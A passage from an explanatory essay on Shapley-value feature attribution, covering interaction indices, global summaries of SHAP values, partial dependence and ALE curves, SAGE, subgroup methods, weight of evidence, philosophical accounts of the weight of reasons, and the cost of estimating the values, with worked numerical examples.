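$$\sum_i m_i a_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}}m_{ij}\min(a_i,a_j),$$

where $a_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ and the $m$'s are the dividends of the weights. For the ship, this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5, which is again 0.8. The coefficient −0.2 is the interaction between the two criteria. It is negative when criteria partly duplicate each other and positive when each is worth more in the presence of the other.

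For payoff functions with larger interactions, Murofushi and Soneda proposed an index in 1993 that averages a pair's joint effect over all the coalitions it could join:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr].$$

The expression in square brackets is how much the contribution of $i$ changes when $j$ is present. For steady income and savings in the loan model, it is 50 − 20 − 10 + 0 = 20, with or without the postcode, so $I_{AB}=20$. Subtracting half of this from each Shapley value leaves 20 for income and 10 for savings, with the other 20 assigned to the pair. These are the amounts the model adds for income, for savings and for having both.

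In the two-feature model whose effects cancel, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 5/4 + 3/4 = −1/2. Subtracting half of it from each Shapley value gives 1/4 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$, so the influence of $x_1$ is visible again. Once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ has no average effect, because its 1/2 and the interaction of −1/2 sum to zero. With two features, these three numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole payoff function.

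With more features, pairwise interactions may not be enough. If three features matter only jointly, each pair gets an interaction of 1/2, although no pair has any effect without the third feature. Subtracting half of each of its two interactions from a feature's Shapley value of 1/3 leaves −1/6, even though no feature ever lowers the payoff. The pair index spreads the three-way effect over the pairs, just as the Shapley value spreads a two-way effect over the features. Listing every dividend avoids this and always recovers the whole payoff function, but there are as many dividends as coalitions.

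Grabisch and Labreuche point out that the utility $2x_1+x_2-\min(x_1,x_2)$ always equals $x_1+\max(x_1,x_2)$. A reader who looked only at the joint term would see a negative interaction in the first version and a positive one in the second. The interaction index avoids this ambiguity because it depends on the payoffs, not on how the function is written. For (1, 1) compared with (0, 0), it is −1 in both versions. But for (1, 0) compared with (0, 1), it is +1, so the sign of an interaction, like the value of a feature, depends on the comparison.

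Twenty features have 190 pairs, and a hundred have 4,950. Once software has calculated every payoff exactly, the interactions take little extra work. With more than about twenty features, it has to estimate them. Each joint effect combines four payoffs, while a marginal contribution combines two, so if the payoff errors are independent and have the same variance, the error in a joint effect has twice the variance of the error in a marginal contribution. A bank can't put 190 interactions in a letter, but it could report the few that are large enough to change how someone would read the main list, which in the loan model means adding one number.

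## Summarising influence over many cases

An applicant wants an explanation of one score, but the bank's managers and its regulator also want to know which features matter most in the model as a whole, and in which direction. The usual method is to compute attributions for many cases and summarise them. A feature's effects can cancel between cases, just as the previous section showed they can cancel between the coalitions of a single case.

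### The product of two features

The simplest example is the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The output is 1 when the features are equal and −1 when they differ, so its average is 0. If we know only one feature, the expected output is still 0. Whichever feature is added first therefore contributes nothing, and the other contributes the whole output. Averaged over the two orders, each feature's Shapley value is +1/2 when the features are equal and −1/2 when they differ.

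The signed mean of these values over all cases is 0. This holds for every model with independent features, even without an interaction, as in $f=100x_1$. SHAP values measure departures from the average output, which cancel out over the whole population.

Signed means are more useful for a group that differs from the comparison group, such as refused applicants compared with accepted ones. Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura (2019), in *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions*, explain a prediction by averaging the signed values of the training cases that influenced it most, giving more weight to the more influential ones.

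### Averaging the size of the effects

To summarise a feature's influence over the whole population, analysts usually report its mean absolute SHAP value, $E\,|\phi_i(X)|$. In the product model this is 1/2 for both features, so it correctly shows that both matter.

The mean absolute value is also 1/2 for both features of the model $(x_1+x_2)/2$, so a bar chart of these values would look the same for this model and the product model. But raising $x_1$ from −1 to 1 always raises the output of $(x_1+x_2)/2$ by 1, while in the product model it raises the output by 2 for half of the cases and lowers it by 2 for the other half.

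Even so, *φ-Table* (2025) finds that a ranking by size is still the common way to report global SHAP results, without the direction of the effects or any measure of uncertainty. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score a chatbot's answers, reports several summaries, including the correlation between a feature and its SHAP values. The correlation is 1 for the sum and 0 for the product, so it distinguishes the two models. However, it can also be 0 for a feature with a U-shaped effect that is the same for everyone.

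Borgonovo and colleagues point out that there is no unique way to aggregate local values. An analyst could also take the largest absolute value or the 95th percentile, and these choices can rank features very differently. Suppose a recent bankruptcy lowers a credit score by 40 points, and 1 percent of applicants have had one. Owning a home adds 2 points, and half of applicants own one. If the two features are independent and don't interact, the SHAP value of bankruptcy is −39.6 for applicants who have had one and +0.4 for everyone else. The SHAP value of home ownership is +1 for owners and −1 for everyone else.

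| Summary of the SHAP values | Bankruptcy | Home ownership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mean absolute value | 0.79 | 1 |
| 95th percentile of absolute values | 0.4 | 1 |
| largest absolute value | 39.6 | 1 |
| variance | 15.84 | 1 |

Home ownership matters more under the first two summaries, and bankruptcy matters more under the last two. Borgonovo and colleagues consider such aggregation ad hoc and recommend checking the results against measures designed for a whole dataset, which I describe below.

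Dropping the features with the smallest mean absolute SHAP values, as analysts often do, is not always safe. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that a feature's SHAP value can be 0 for every real case even though the model's output depends on it. This can happen because the calculation runs the model on artificial combinations of features, whose outputs can hide the dependence. The paper proposes averaging the absolute SHAP values over these artificial combinations too.

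### Curves instead of numbers

A single number also can't show that a feature raises the output up to a point and then lowers it. To show this, analysts plot the output against the feature's value.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the model's output for a single case changes as feature $j$ varies and the case's other features, $x_{-j}$, stay fixed. Its height at the value $a$ is $f(a,x_{-j})$, with no averaging. In the product model, the ICE curve for $x_1$ rises from −1 to 1 if the case has $x_2=1$, and falls from 1 to −1 if it has $x_2=-1$.

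The partial dependence curve is the average of everyone's ICE curves:

$$PD_j(a)=E[f(a,X_{-j})].$$

In the product model, half of the ICE curves rise and half fall, so the partial dependence curve is flat at 0. A reader who saw only this curve would conclude that $x_1$ has no effect on the output.

Like the marginal definition of absence, partial dependence relies on impossible cases, because it gives everyone the value $a$. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of this by making only small changes to real cases:

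$$ALE_j(a)=\int_{z_0}^{a}E\!\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_j}\,\middle|\,X_j=z\right]dz,$$

where $z_0$ is the feature's lowest value. In practice, software divides the feature's range into intervals. For each case in an interval, it runs the model at the interval's upper and lower ends and takes the difference. It then averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right.

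The partial dependence and ALE curves can differ greatly when features are correlated. Suppose the output is $3x_1+x_3$ when $x_3$ is positive and $-3x_1+x_3$ otherwise, and both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The partial dependence curve for $x_1$ is flat because the slopes of 3 and −3 cancel. If the features are independent, the ALE curve is flat for the same reason. But if $x_3$ is always nearly equal to $x_1$, the slope is 3 in almost all cases where $x_1$ is positive and −3 in almost all cases where it is negative, so the ALE curve is a V. The partial dependence curve stays flat because half of the outputs it averages come from combinations of $x_1$ and $x_3$ that hardly ever occur.

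### Credit for accuracy and for variance

All of these summaries describe the model's outputs, whether or not the outputs are right. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, divide up the model's accuracy instead. Their method, SAGE, uses the payoff

$$v(S)=E[\ell(f_\emptyset,Y)]-E[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)],$$

where $Y$ is the true outcome, $\ell$ is a measure of error such as the squared difference, and $f_S$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The payoff is how much the error falls when the model gets those features. A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value in this game. It is also the average, over all cases, of the SHAP values for the reduction in error.

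A feature can move predictions a lot and still make them worse. Suppose the true outcome is just $x_1$, but the model has overfitted to noise and predicts $x_1+x_2$. Both features are again independent and equal to +1 or −1.

| Features known | Expected output | Mean squared error | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | 2 | −1 |
| both | $x_1+x_2$ | 1 | 0 |

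Each feature has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1, but the SAGE values are 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. The model would predict perfectly without $x_2$, but with $x_2$ it does no better than always guessing 0.

This makes SAGE useful for finding which feature in a dataset is faulty. Covert and colleagues trained a model on a Portuguese bank's marketing records, then tampered with one feature at a time in the test data. When they shifted the month by one, the model became less accurate and the month's SAGE value fell sharply.

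Another experiment tested whether SAGE values predict how useful a set of features is. For each dataset, new models were trained on several thousand sets of features, and each model's performance was compared with the sum of its features' SAGE values. The correlation was 0.99 for the bank's records and 0.49 for images of handwritten digits. Permutation tests, which shuffle one feature at a time and measure how much accuracy the model loses, produced almost the same correlations. This evidence gives little reason to prefer SAGE to the simpler permutation tests.

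SAGE values are also a poor guide to which features to keep, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns. If a dataset contains two copies of a feature, SAGE's official definition splits the credit equally between them, so both may rank below a weaker feature even though the model needs one of them. The definition also uses conditional payoffs, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* objects that these give most features some credit, which makes the list of important features too long to use. Covert and colleagues' software instead samples absent features from the marginal distribution, so its values better reflect what the model uses.

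When the true outcomes are unknown, an analyst can divide the variance of the outputs instead, with the payoff

$$v(S)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[f(X)\mid X_S]\bigr).$$

This payoff is how much of the variation in outputs the features in $S$ account for. In the product model, the variance is 1 and each feature gets half. Of two older measures, the first-order index counts only what a feature explains alone, which is 0 here, and the total index counts every interaction in full, which gives 1 for each feature. When features are independent, a feature's Shapley share is at least its first-order index and at most its total index. Like mean absolute SHAP values, the Shapley share does not reflect accuracy, and in the example with noise it gives both features equal credit.

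Borgonovo and colleagues explain that these variance shares are averages of local values. For a single case, the payoff is the squared departure from the average output, $(E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]-E[f(X)])^2$. Its average over all cases is the variance payoff, so by additivity the local Shapley values average to the variance shares. An analyst can therefore look at the local values before averaging them, with no extra computation.

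One study summarised influence across many cases for a neural network that predicts the health insurance premiums of 986 people from ten features. Age had the largest share of the variance over the whole dataset, but among people aged 30 to 40, organ transplant history had the largest share. Some of this change was inevitable because ages vary much less within a ten-year band. Compared with the average policyholder, age lowered the predicted premiums of people under 30 and raised those of people over 50.

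### Finding groups with similar effects

Borgonovo and colleagues chose the age band themselves. Regional methods search for groups in which a feature affects every case in nearly the same way, so that an average describes everyone in the group fairly well. One of these methods is GADGET, from Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. With ICE curves, it works like this:

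1. Choose the features whose effects you want to describe, and the features that may define the groups.
2. Draw an ICE curve for every case and feature of interest, and shift each curve so that its mean is 0. This removes differences in height, which come from the other features' own effects, and leaves differences in shape.
3. At each value along the curve, take the squared distance between each case's curve and the average curve. The sum of these distances is the feature's heterogeneity, and it is 0 if all the curves have the same shape.
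4. Try every way of splitting the cases in two at some value of one feature, such as age 32 or below and above 32. For each split, recompute the heterogeneity within the two groups and add up the results.
5. Keep the split with the lowest total, then repeat the search within each group. Stop when the groups become too small, the tree too deep or the improvement too slight.

The product model has four possible cases. The centred curves for $x_1$ are each 1 away from the flat average at both values of $x_1$, so the heterogeneity is 8. Splitting on $x_2$ reduces it to 0. In the group with $x_2=1$, the model is $f=x_1$, and recomputing the SHAP values within that group attributes the whole output to $x_1$.

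Herbinger and colleagues tried GADGET on the model with slopes of 3 and −3. They simulated 500 cases with independent features and some noise, and trained a small neural network on them. The partial dependence curve for $x_1$ was almost flat. GADGET split the cases once, at $x_3=-0.003$, near the correct value of 0. The split removed 98.6 percent of the heterogeneity in the effect of $x_1$ and produced one group with a rising curve and one with a falling curve.

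They also applied it to a model that imitates the COMPAS risk scores of 3,373 defendants. Averaged over everyone, the predicted risk was slightly higher for African-American defendants than for white ones. GADGET split the defendants by age and then by number of prior crimes, which removed 86 percent of the heterogeneity. The racial difference was small among older defendants with few prior crimes and younger ones with many. It was larger among older defendants with many and younger ones with few. An auditor who looked only at the average would have missed this. (Some of the pattern may come from the scale. The groups with small differences had the lowest and highest predicted risks, where even a constant effect on the log-odds changes the probability less.)

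GADGET can use SHAP values instead of ICE curves, but then it should recompute them after every split. A Shapley value includes only a third of a three-way interaction, so a complicated one is hard to see at first. In a simulation with nested interactions, GADGET made a second level of splits in about 90 percent of runs when it recomputed the values, and in 10 percent when it didn't.

Later methods extend the idea. CohEx (2025) clusters cases with similar SHAP values. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) treats heterogeneity as one reason explanation methods disagree. A method that counts interactions in full and one that ignores them give different answers only if there are interactions, and the marginal and conditional definitions of absence differ only if features are dependent. GRANITE searches for groups in which two chosen methods agree. On a model of hourly bicycle rentals,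 one level of splits left 30 percent of the disagreement between individual and average curves, two levels left 12 percent, and three left 4 percent. The most useful split was between working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, and other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

Three levels can produce eight groups, each with its own curves to read. The method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends, and may need many groups when effects change gradually.

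### When a global ranking misleads

A ranking of features by influence can change with the population even when the model stays the same. If 10 percent of the applicants in the earlier example had been bankrupt, instead of 1 percent, the mean absolute SHAP value of bankruptcy would be 7.2 instead of 0.79. Bankruptcy would move from below home ownership to far above it. A bank that moves into a new market should therefore recompute its rankings.

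*Beyond Global Importance* (Kozlova, Helo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a feature ranking changes within one population. The method divides the cases into groups and computes each feature's share of the variance in each group. For two groups, the index is the fraction of importance that has to move between features to turn one group's list of shares into the other's. If two features have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 in one group, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other, the index is 0.6. With more than two groups, the index is the average over all pairs of groups.

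They tested it on a model of the carbon footprint of wooden pallets. When they grouped the simulated results by total emissions, the index was 0.54. The amount of timber had a negligible share overall but was influential in the groups with intermediate emissions.

The same model shows why the direction of an effect needs a separate check. Using each pallet more times lowers emissions if discarded pallets go to landfill, but raises emissions if they are incinerated, because the accounting rules give credit for burning wood in place of fossil fuel. Yet when Kozlova and colleagues grouped the cases by landfill and incineration, the index was only 0.03. Variance has no sign, so a feature with equally strong but opposite effects in two groups seems equally important in both. In the product model, an extreme case, $x_1$ accounts for all of the variance whether $x_2$ is 1 or −1, so the index is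 0.

A scatter plot of a feature's SHAP values against its actual values can reveal such a reversal. If a feature doesn't interact with any others, its marginal SHAP value depends only on its own value, and the points form a single curve. Wide vertical scatter therefore suggests interaction, provided the software has estimated the values accurately. In the product model, some cases with $x_1=1$ have a SHAP value of +1/2 and others have −1/2. Colouring the points by $x_2$ would show why, but with many features it can be hard to find the right one to colour by.

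A ranking can also change when the bank retrains its model, even if the population stays the same. If two features carry nearly the same information, the model may rely on one rather than the other by chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) finds this instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. It also proves that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can order every feature while both reflecting the individual model and staying the same after retraining, so a bank that wants a stable ranking has to accept ties.

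## Measuring features as evidence or as reasons

A Shapley value is a share of the difference between two outputs. When people weigh a decision, they more often ask how strongly each consideration supports a conclusion. A doctor may regard a fever as strong or weak evidence of flu without thinking of that strength as a share of a total. Statisticians and philosophers have developed measures of such support, and some researchers have used them to explain models.

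### Weight of evidence

The weight of evidence is the log of a likelihood ratio. For a hypothesis $h$ and a piece of evidence $e$,

$$\mathrm{woe}(h:e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not }h)}.$$

If 80 percent of patients with flu have a fever and 20 percent of other patients do, the ratio is 4, so a fever has a weight of log 4, or 1.39, in favour of flu. A negative weight would count against flu. The idea goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878, and the British statistician I. J. Good popularised it from 1950.

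Bayes' rule says that the weight is exactly what the evidence adds to the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(\text{not }h\mid e)}=\log\frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not }h)}+\mathrm{woe}(h:e).$$

If one patient in five has flu, a fever raises the probability of flu from 20 to 50 percent. If only one in a hundred has it, a fever raises the probability from 1 to 4 percent. The change in probability is ten times larger in the first case, but the weight is 1.39 in both, because it doesn't depend on how common flu is.

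Now suppose the patient also has chills, which occur in 60 percent of patients with flu and 15 percent of others. The ratio is again 4, so chills have the same weight as a fever. The weight of the two together depends on how they are related:

| | Independent | Dependent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| probability of both, with flu | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| probability of both, without flu | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| likelihood ratio | 16 | 4 |
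| total weight | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| probability of flu, starting from 20 percent | 80 percent | 50 percent |

In the first column, fever and chills are independent among patients with flu and among patients without it, so their weights add. In the second column, only patients with a fever get chills, and three-quarters of them do, whether or not they have flu. So someone who already knows about the fever learns nothing more about flu from the chills.

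A chain rule covers both columns:

$$\mathrm{woe}(h:e_1,e_2)=\mathrm{woe}(h:e_1)+\mathrm{woe}(h:e_2\mid e_1).$$

In the dependent case, the last term is log(0.75/0.75), which is 0. If we take the chills first, they get the whole 1.39 and the fever gets nothing, since everyone with chills has a fever. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.69 each. This average is the Shapley value when a coalition's payoff is its weight of evidence, so the two approaches differ more in how they handle order than in their arithmetic.

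### Explaining a model with evidence

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) bases a method of explanation on this measure. The method draws on research suggesting that people explain things to each other by contrasting one possibility with another and ruling out alternatives in stages. It takes the same approach to models that sort cases into many classes. If the model predicts flu, the first step might explain why it favoured viral diseases over bacterial ones, and the second why it favoured flu over other viral diseases. Each step shows the log-odds before the evidence, the weight of each feature or group of features, and the total. When the classes have no natural grouping, the software searches for a division that the evidence strongly supports and that splits the remaining classes roughly in half.

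The analyst computes the weights from the probability of the features given each class. Most models don't calculate this probability, so the analyst estimates it by fitting a second model to the first one's predictions. If that is too hard, the analyst can assume that the features are independent within each class. In the dependent column above, this assumption would put the probability of flu at 80 percent instead of 50. Without the assumption, the weights depend on the order of the features. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest choosing the order from known dependencies, at random, or by the size of the weights.

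In tests of estimating the weights from a limited sample, the errors shrank with more data and grew with more features. These tests were favourable because the model and the estimator both assumed independent features. On all but one of the benchmark datasets, the method's weights were about as stable as LIME and SHAP values, or more stable, under small changes to the input.

Ten machine-learning practitioners took part in the user study. Each took a tutorial of about 40 minutes and then answered questions about a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories, such as business and lifestyle, from 59 features. The method displays the prior separately partly to stop people from neglecting it, but seven of the ten struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ended up ignoring them or using them incorrectly. Even so, the participants could answer questions in the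 main task where the priors were relevant. Some confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

The step-by-step explanations did better. Seven participants accurately answered questions about why the model had not predicted certain categories, and they said that a single list of weights could not have told them this. The study shows that practitioners can use these explanations, but it doesn't show that they are easier to use than Shapley values, because nobody used SHAP for comparison and ten people are too few for statistics.

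A later proposal, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), lets a decision-maker pick a hypothesis and see the evidence for and against it. It also distinguishes a feature's weight in the model from its importance, which a human expert judges. A doctor might discount a finding that has a large weight but no medical significance.

*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) applies weight of evidence to the attributions themselves. The hypothesis is that certain features are the relevant ones in a case, and the evidence is a series of repeated runs of LIME or SHAP. The more often the runs select exactly those features, the greater the weight. If the hypothesis came from the average of the same runs, a large weight shows only that the method's results are consistent, and they could still be wrong.

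### The weight of a reason

Whether a bank should lend depends on what it would gain or lose, as well as on the evidence that the borrower will repay. *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons* (Sher, 2018) presents a formal model of reasons for action. It examines how the weights of several reasons combine, and how weighing reasons relates to choosing the act with the highest expected value.

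The guiding idea is that a reason's weight is the effect that learning it would have on the desirability of an act. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Sher on the weight of reasons*, explains why we can't measure this effect by simply subtracting the expected value of an act $A$ without a fact $R$ from the expected value of $A$ given $R$. Suppose $R$ is that I will win the lottery and $A$ is getting a coffee. Having a coffee and winning the lottery is much better than having a coffee and not winning, so $R$ greatly raises the expected value of $A$, even though winning the lottery is no reason to get a coffee.

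Sher solves this lottery problem by always comparing an act with an alternative $B$, such as staying in the office. The expected advantage of $A$ over $B$ is

$$EV(A\text{ vs }B)=\sum_s P(s)\,[V(A,s)-V(B,s)],$$

where $s$ runs over the possible states of the world and $V(A,s)$ is the value of doing $A$ in state $s$. The weight of $R$ is the change in this advantage on learning $R$:

$$w(R)=EV(A\text{ vs }B\mid R)-EV(A\text{ vs }B).$$

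Winning the lottery makes both acts better by the same amount, so it drops out of the difference and gets a weight of 0.

To apply the formula, suppose a lender gains 10 from approving a loan if the applicant repays, loses 40 if the applicant doesn't, and gains or loses nothing by refusing. Before looking at the application, the lender thinks there is an 80 percent chance of repayment. Of people who repay, 45 percent have a steady income and 55 percent have savings. Of people who don't, 20 percent have a steady income and 30 percent have savings. The two features are independent within each group.

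| What the lender knows | Probability of repayment | Expected advantage of approving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.80 | 0 |
| steady income | 0.90 | 5 |
| savings | 0.88 | 4 |
| both | 0.943 | 7.14 |

A steady income has a weight of 5 as a reason to approve, and savings have a weight of 4. If defaults cost the lender 90 instead of 40, a steady income's weight as a reason would double to 10, but its weight of evidence would stay at log 2.25, or 0.81.

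Two reasons are independent in Sher's sense if learning either one leaves the weight of the other unchanged. Their weights then add. When they are not independent, a chain rule applies:

$$w(R_1\text{ and }R_2)=w(R_1)+w(R_2\mid R_1).$$

This holds because we can learn the reasons one at a time, and the two changes in expected advantage sum to the total change. If $R_2$ has the same weight whether or not we know $R_1$, the last term is $w(R_2)$. In the lender's case, savings add 4 alone but only 2.14 once we know about the steady income, so the total is 7.14, not 9. The features are independent as evidence but not as reasons, because a probability already at 0.9 has less room to rise.

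Nair (2021), in *Adding Up Reasons*, sees an advantage in Sher's decision-theoretic approach, which can accommodate the structural difference between reasons for action and probabilities. Because of this difference, the tools that work for reasons for belief don't carry over directly to reasons for action.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz's main objection is that a fact of which we are already nearly certain can carry almost no weight. A little algebra shows why. Sher's weight equals

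$$w(R)=\bigl(1-P(R)\bigr)\,\bigl[EV(A\text{ vs }B\mid R)-EV(A\text{ vs }B\mid\text{not }R)\bigr],$$

so it shrinks to nothing as $P(R)$ approaches 1, unless the difference in brackets is enormous. Of the lender's applicants, 40 percent have a steady income. The advantage of approving is 5 for them and −3.33 for the others, a difference of 8.33, and 60 percent of that is 5. If the lender has seen a payslip and is 99 percent sure of the income, its weight falls to 0.08. But the income is surely as good a reason to approve the loan as it was before.

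Sher answers that $P$ is a "deliberative probability" rather than the person's actual confidence. Schwarz takes this to mean that we temporarily suspend all our information while deliberating, and finds it bizarre. Sher also thinks the wrongness of murder is a very strong reason not to commit it. For the formula to give this result, the deliberative probability that murder is wrong must be very close to zero. Schwarz can't see why suspending our information would leave us almost certain that murder isn't wrong. The probabilities seem to come from our judgements about the weight of reasons, which they were supposed to explain. If so, we can't check whether two reasons are independent without relying on those judgements.

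The same problem affects conditional weights. Suppose we learn that either murder is wrong or the next ten lottery draws will all produce the same number. This makes it more probable that murder is wrong, and so lowers the weight of that reason, even though what we learned has no bearing on the reason's strength.

Sher also considers treating weights as basic and deriving values and probabilities from them. Schwarz objects that, under the first axiom of that version, two different reasons can never have the same weight.

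Schwarz's alternative doesn't need a second act. It uses a version of decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which acts are propositions like any others. Every proposition has a value $V$, and one that is certain to be true has a value of 0. The weight of a reason is then

$$w(R,A)=V(A\text{ and }R)-V(A)-V(R).$$

Subtracting $V(R)$ removes the benefit of winning the lottery, which we would have with or without the coffee. The formula has the same form as the interaction between two features. It measures what the act and the fact are worth together beyond what each is worth separately. This seems right to me, since hunger makes eating bread better without being good in itself.

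Improbable facts still tend to get larger weights under this formula. To correct this, Schwarz suggests comparing how much the act improves things if $R$ is true with how much it improves them if $R$ is false:

$$[V(A\text{ and }R)-V(R)]-[V(A\text{ and not }R)-V(\text{not }R)].$$

In the lender's choice between approving and refusing, the same idea gives a steady income a weight of 8.33, however sure the lender already is. Schwarz isn't certain that either formula models reasons well. Both can treat a symptom as a cause. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. These facts are no reason to avoid smoking, but the first formula counts them as a reason because smoking is evidence of having the gene. Schwarz proposes fixing this by defining $V$ causally, much as Heskes and colleagues redefined the payoff in causal Shapley values.

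### Reasons vectors for neurons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, treat the parts of a neural network as reasons for belief. Their method scores neurons, the units whose numerical activations pass from layer to layer, instead of the network's inputs. It is based on axioms from Leitgeb's *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons*, under which the strength of a reason determines the ratio of new odds to old odds.

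The computation has four steps:

1. Choose a set of situations, such as 1,024 images of handwritten digits with their labels.
2. Run the network on each one and record the neuron's activation. The list of activations is the neuron's reasons vector.
3. Start with a probability for each situation, usually the same for all. Multiply each probability by $e^a$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation in that situation, and rescale so that they sum to 1.
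4. Pick a proposition, such as "the image shows a 3". The neuron's strength for it is half the log of the ratio between its new odds and its old odds.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when the digit is a 3 and −1 otherwise. The odds of a 3 rise by a factor of $e^2$, so the strength is 1. A neuron can have positive strengths for several propositions, which suits real networks, where neurons often respond to more than one concept. For a group of neurons, the method adds their vectors.

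Hornischer and Leitgeb first tried this on LeNet, a network that reads handwritten digits. Strengths were low in the early layers and higher in the later ones, and each output neuron had a high strength for its own digit. To test whether the network used the neurons as the strengths suggested, they changed activations in a late layer. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons with the strongest negative strengths for that digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network stopped predicting the digit every time. Altering 20 neurons that much might well spoil a prediction anyway, so their harder test is more informative. They tried to make the network predict a chosen digit from images of other digits by reversing the 20 neurons with the strongest positive strengths for the chosen digit. This worked about 60 percent of the time for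 seven of the ten digits.

They also trained a copy of the network to give its output neurons high strengths for the correct digits. It was as accurate as an ordinary copy and more robust to noise designed to cause mistakes. With moderate noise, its accuracy was 78.6 percent, compared with 69.9 for the ordinary copy, and with more noise it was 44.6 percent, compared with 27.1. A second way of training for better reasons improved the results of the tests on neurons even more but didn't improve robustness, so better reasons don't guarantee a more robust network. An experiment on predicting incomes fairly for men and women gave small gains that differed between two versions of the task.

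The last test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, which classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 91.2 percent accuracy. Hornischer and Leitgeb reversed the five neurons in the last layer with the highest strengths for positive sentiment and set the five with the most negative strengths to their averages. This flipped 97.9 percent of correct "positive" answers, and the corresponding change flipped 98.6 percent of correct "negative" ones. Since the model had only two answers to choose from, these neurons might have had more to do with the answer than with sentiment. But adjusting them also made the model's free writing about the film *Titanic* noticeably more positive or negative, which is better evidence that they carry sentiment.

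The method takes little compute because it needs only ordinary runs of the network. But a neuron's strength depends only on when the neuron is active, not on what its activity does. A neuron that no later layer used could therefore have a high strength, just as an unused postcode can get credit under the conditional definition of absence. The evidence that the network uses these neurons comes from the changes to activations. A later section discusses whether a network that uses them is thereby acting on reasons. Hornischer and Leitgeb acknowledge that they have not yet tested larger models and harder tasks.

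### Can a consideration keep a fixed weight?

Philosophers disagree about whether a reason has the same weight wherever it appears. Atomists think it does, while holists think its weight can change with the circumstances. Sher presents the formal model partly as a contribution to this debate. We can also ask whether a feature has the same weight wherever it appears.

A Shapley value is a single number that averages a feature's contributions to different coalitions, such as the 10 or 30 points that savings add in the loan model. These contributions are all equal only if the feature doesn't interact with the others.

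A finding's weight of evidence stays the same whatever other findings are known if the findings are independent within each class. Otherwise it can change, and even switch sign. Suppose, as before, that only patients with a fever get chills, but now chills occur in 60 percent of patients with flu and 20 percent of others. On their own, chills favour flu, with a weight of 1.10. But only 20 percent of patients without flu have a fever, so all of those with a fever have chills, compared with three-quarters of the feverish patients with flu. Once we know a patient has a fever, chills have a weight of −0.29 and count slightly against flu.

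In Hornischer and Leitgeb's method, a neuron's vector is fixed once the analyst has chosen the situations. Vectors always add, but strengths don't always do so. For example, if two of four images show a 3, and a neuron has an activation of 2 for one of those two and 0 for the other three images, its strength for "the image shows a 3" is 0.72. If a second neuron has the same activations, the pair has a strength of 1.66, so the second adds 0.95. The second neuron has a larger effect because the first has already made the image they both respond to more probable.

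Whether a weight is fixed also depends on the scale. A steady income and savings are independent evidence that the lender's applicant will repay, so on the log-odds scale the income has a weight of 0.81 whether or not the lender knows about the savings. As a reason to approve the loan, the income has a weight of 5 before the lender learns about the savings and 3.14 afterwards. An atomist talking about evidence and a holist talking about reasons for action could therefore both be right about this applicant.

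## Estimating the values and checking their stability

The worked examples so far had few enough features that we could calculate every payoff. Most real models have too many, so software estimates the Shapley values, and the estimates can change from one run to the next.

### The cost of an exact answer

A model with $d$ features has $2^d$ coalitions. Under the marginal definition, each coalition's payoff is an average over background rows, the cases that supply values for absent features. The table assumes 100 background rows and a computer that runs the model a million times per second.

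| Features | Coalitions | Model runs | Time to explain one case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 0.1 seconds |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 107 billion | 30 hours |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³² | 4 × 10¹⁸ years |

A faster computer would help with exact calculation for 30 features but not for 100. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact calculation for neural networks belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists consider even harder than NP-hard ones, so a method that is fast for every network probably doesn't exist. The alternatives are to sample or to exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

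### Sampling orders

The Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which features can join, so the simplest estimate averages over a random sample of orders:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start with every feature absent and record the payoff.
3. Add the features one at a time in that order, recording the payoff after each.
4. Credit each feature with the change that occurred when it joined.
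5. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's credits.

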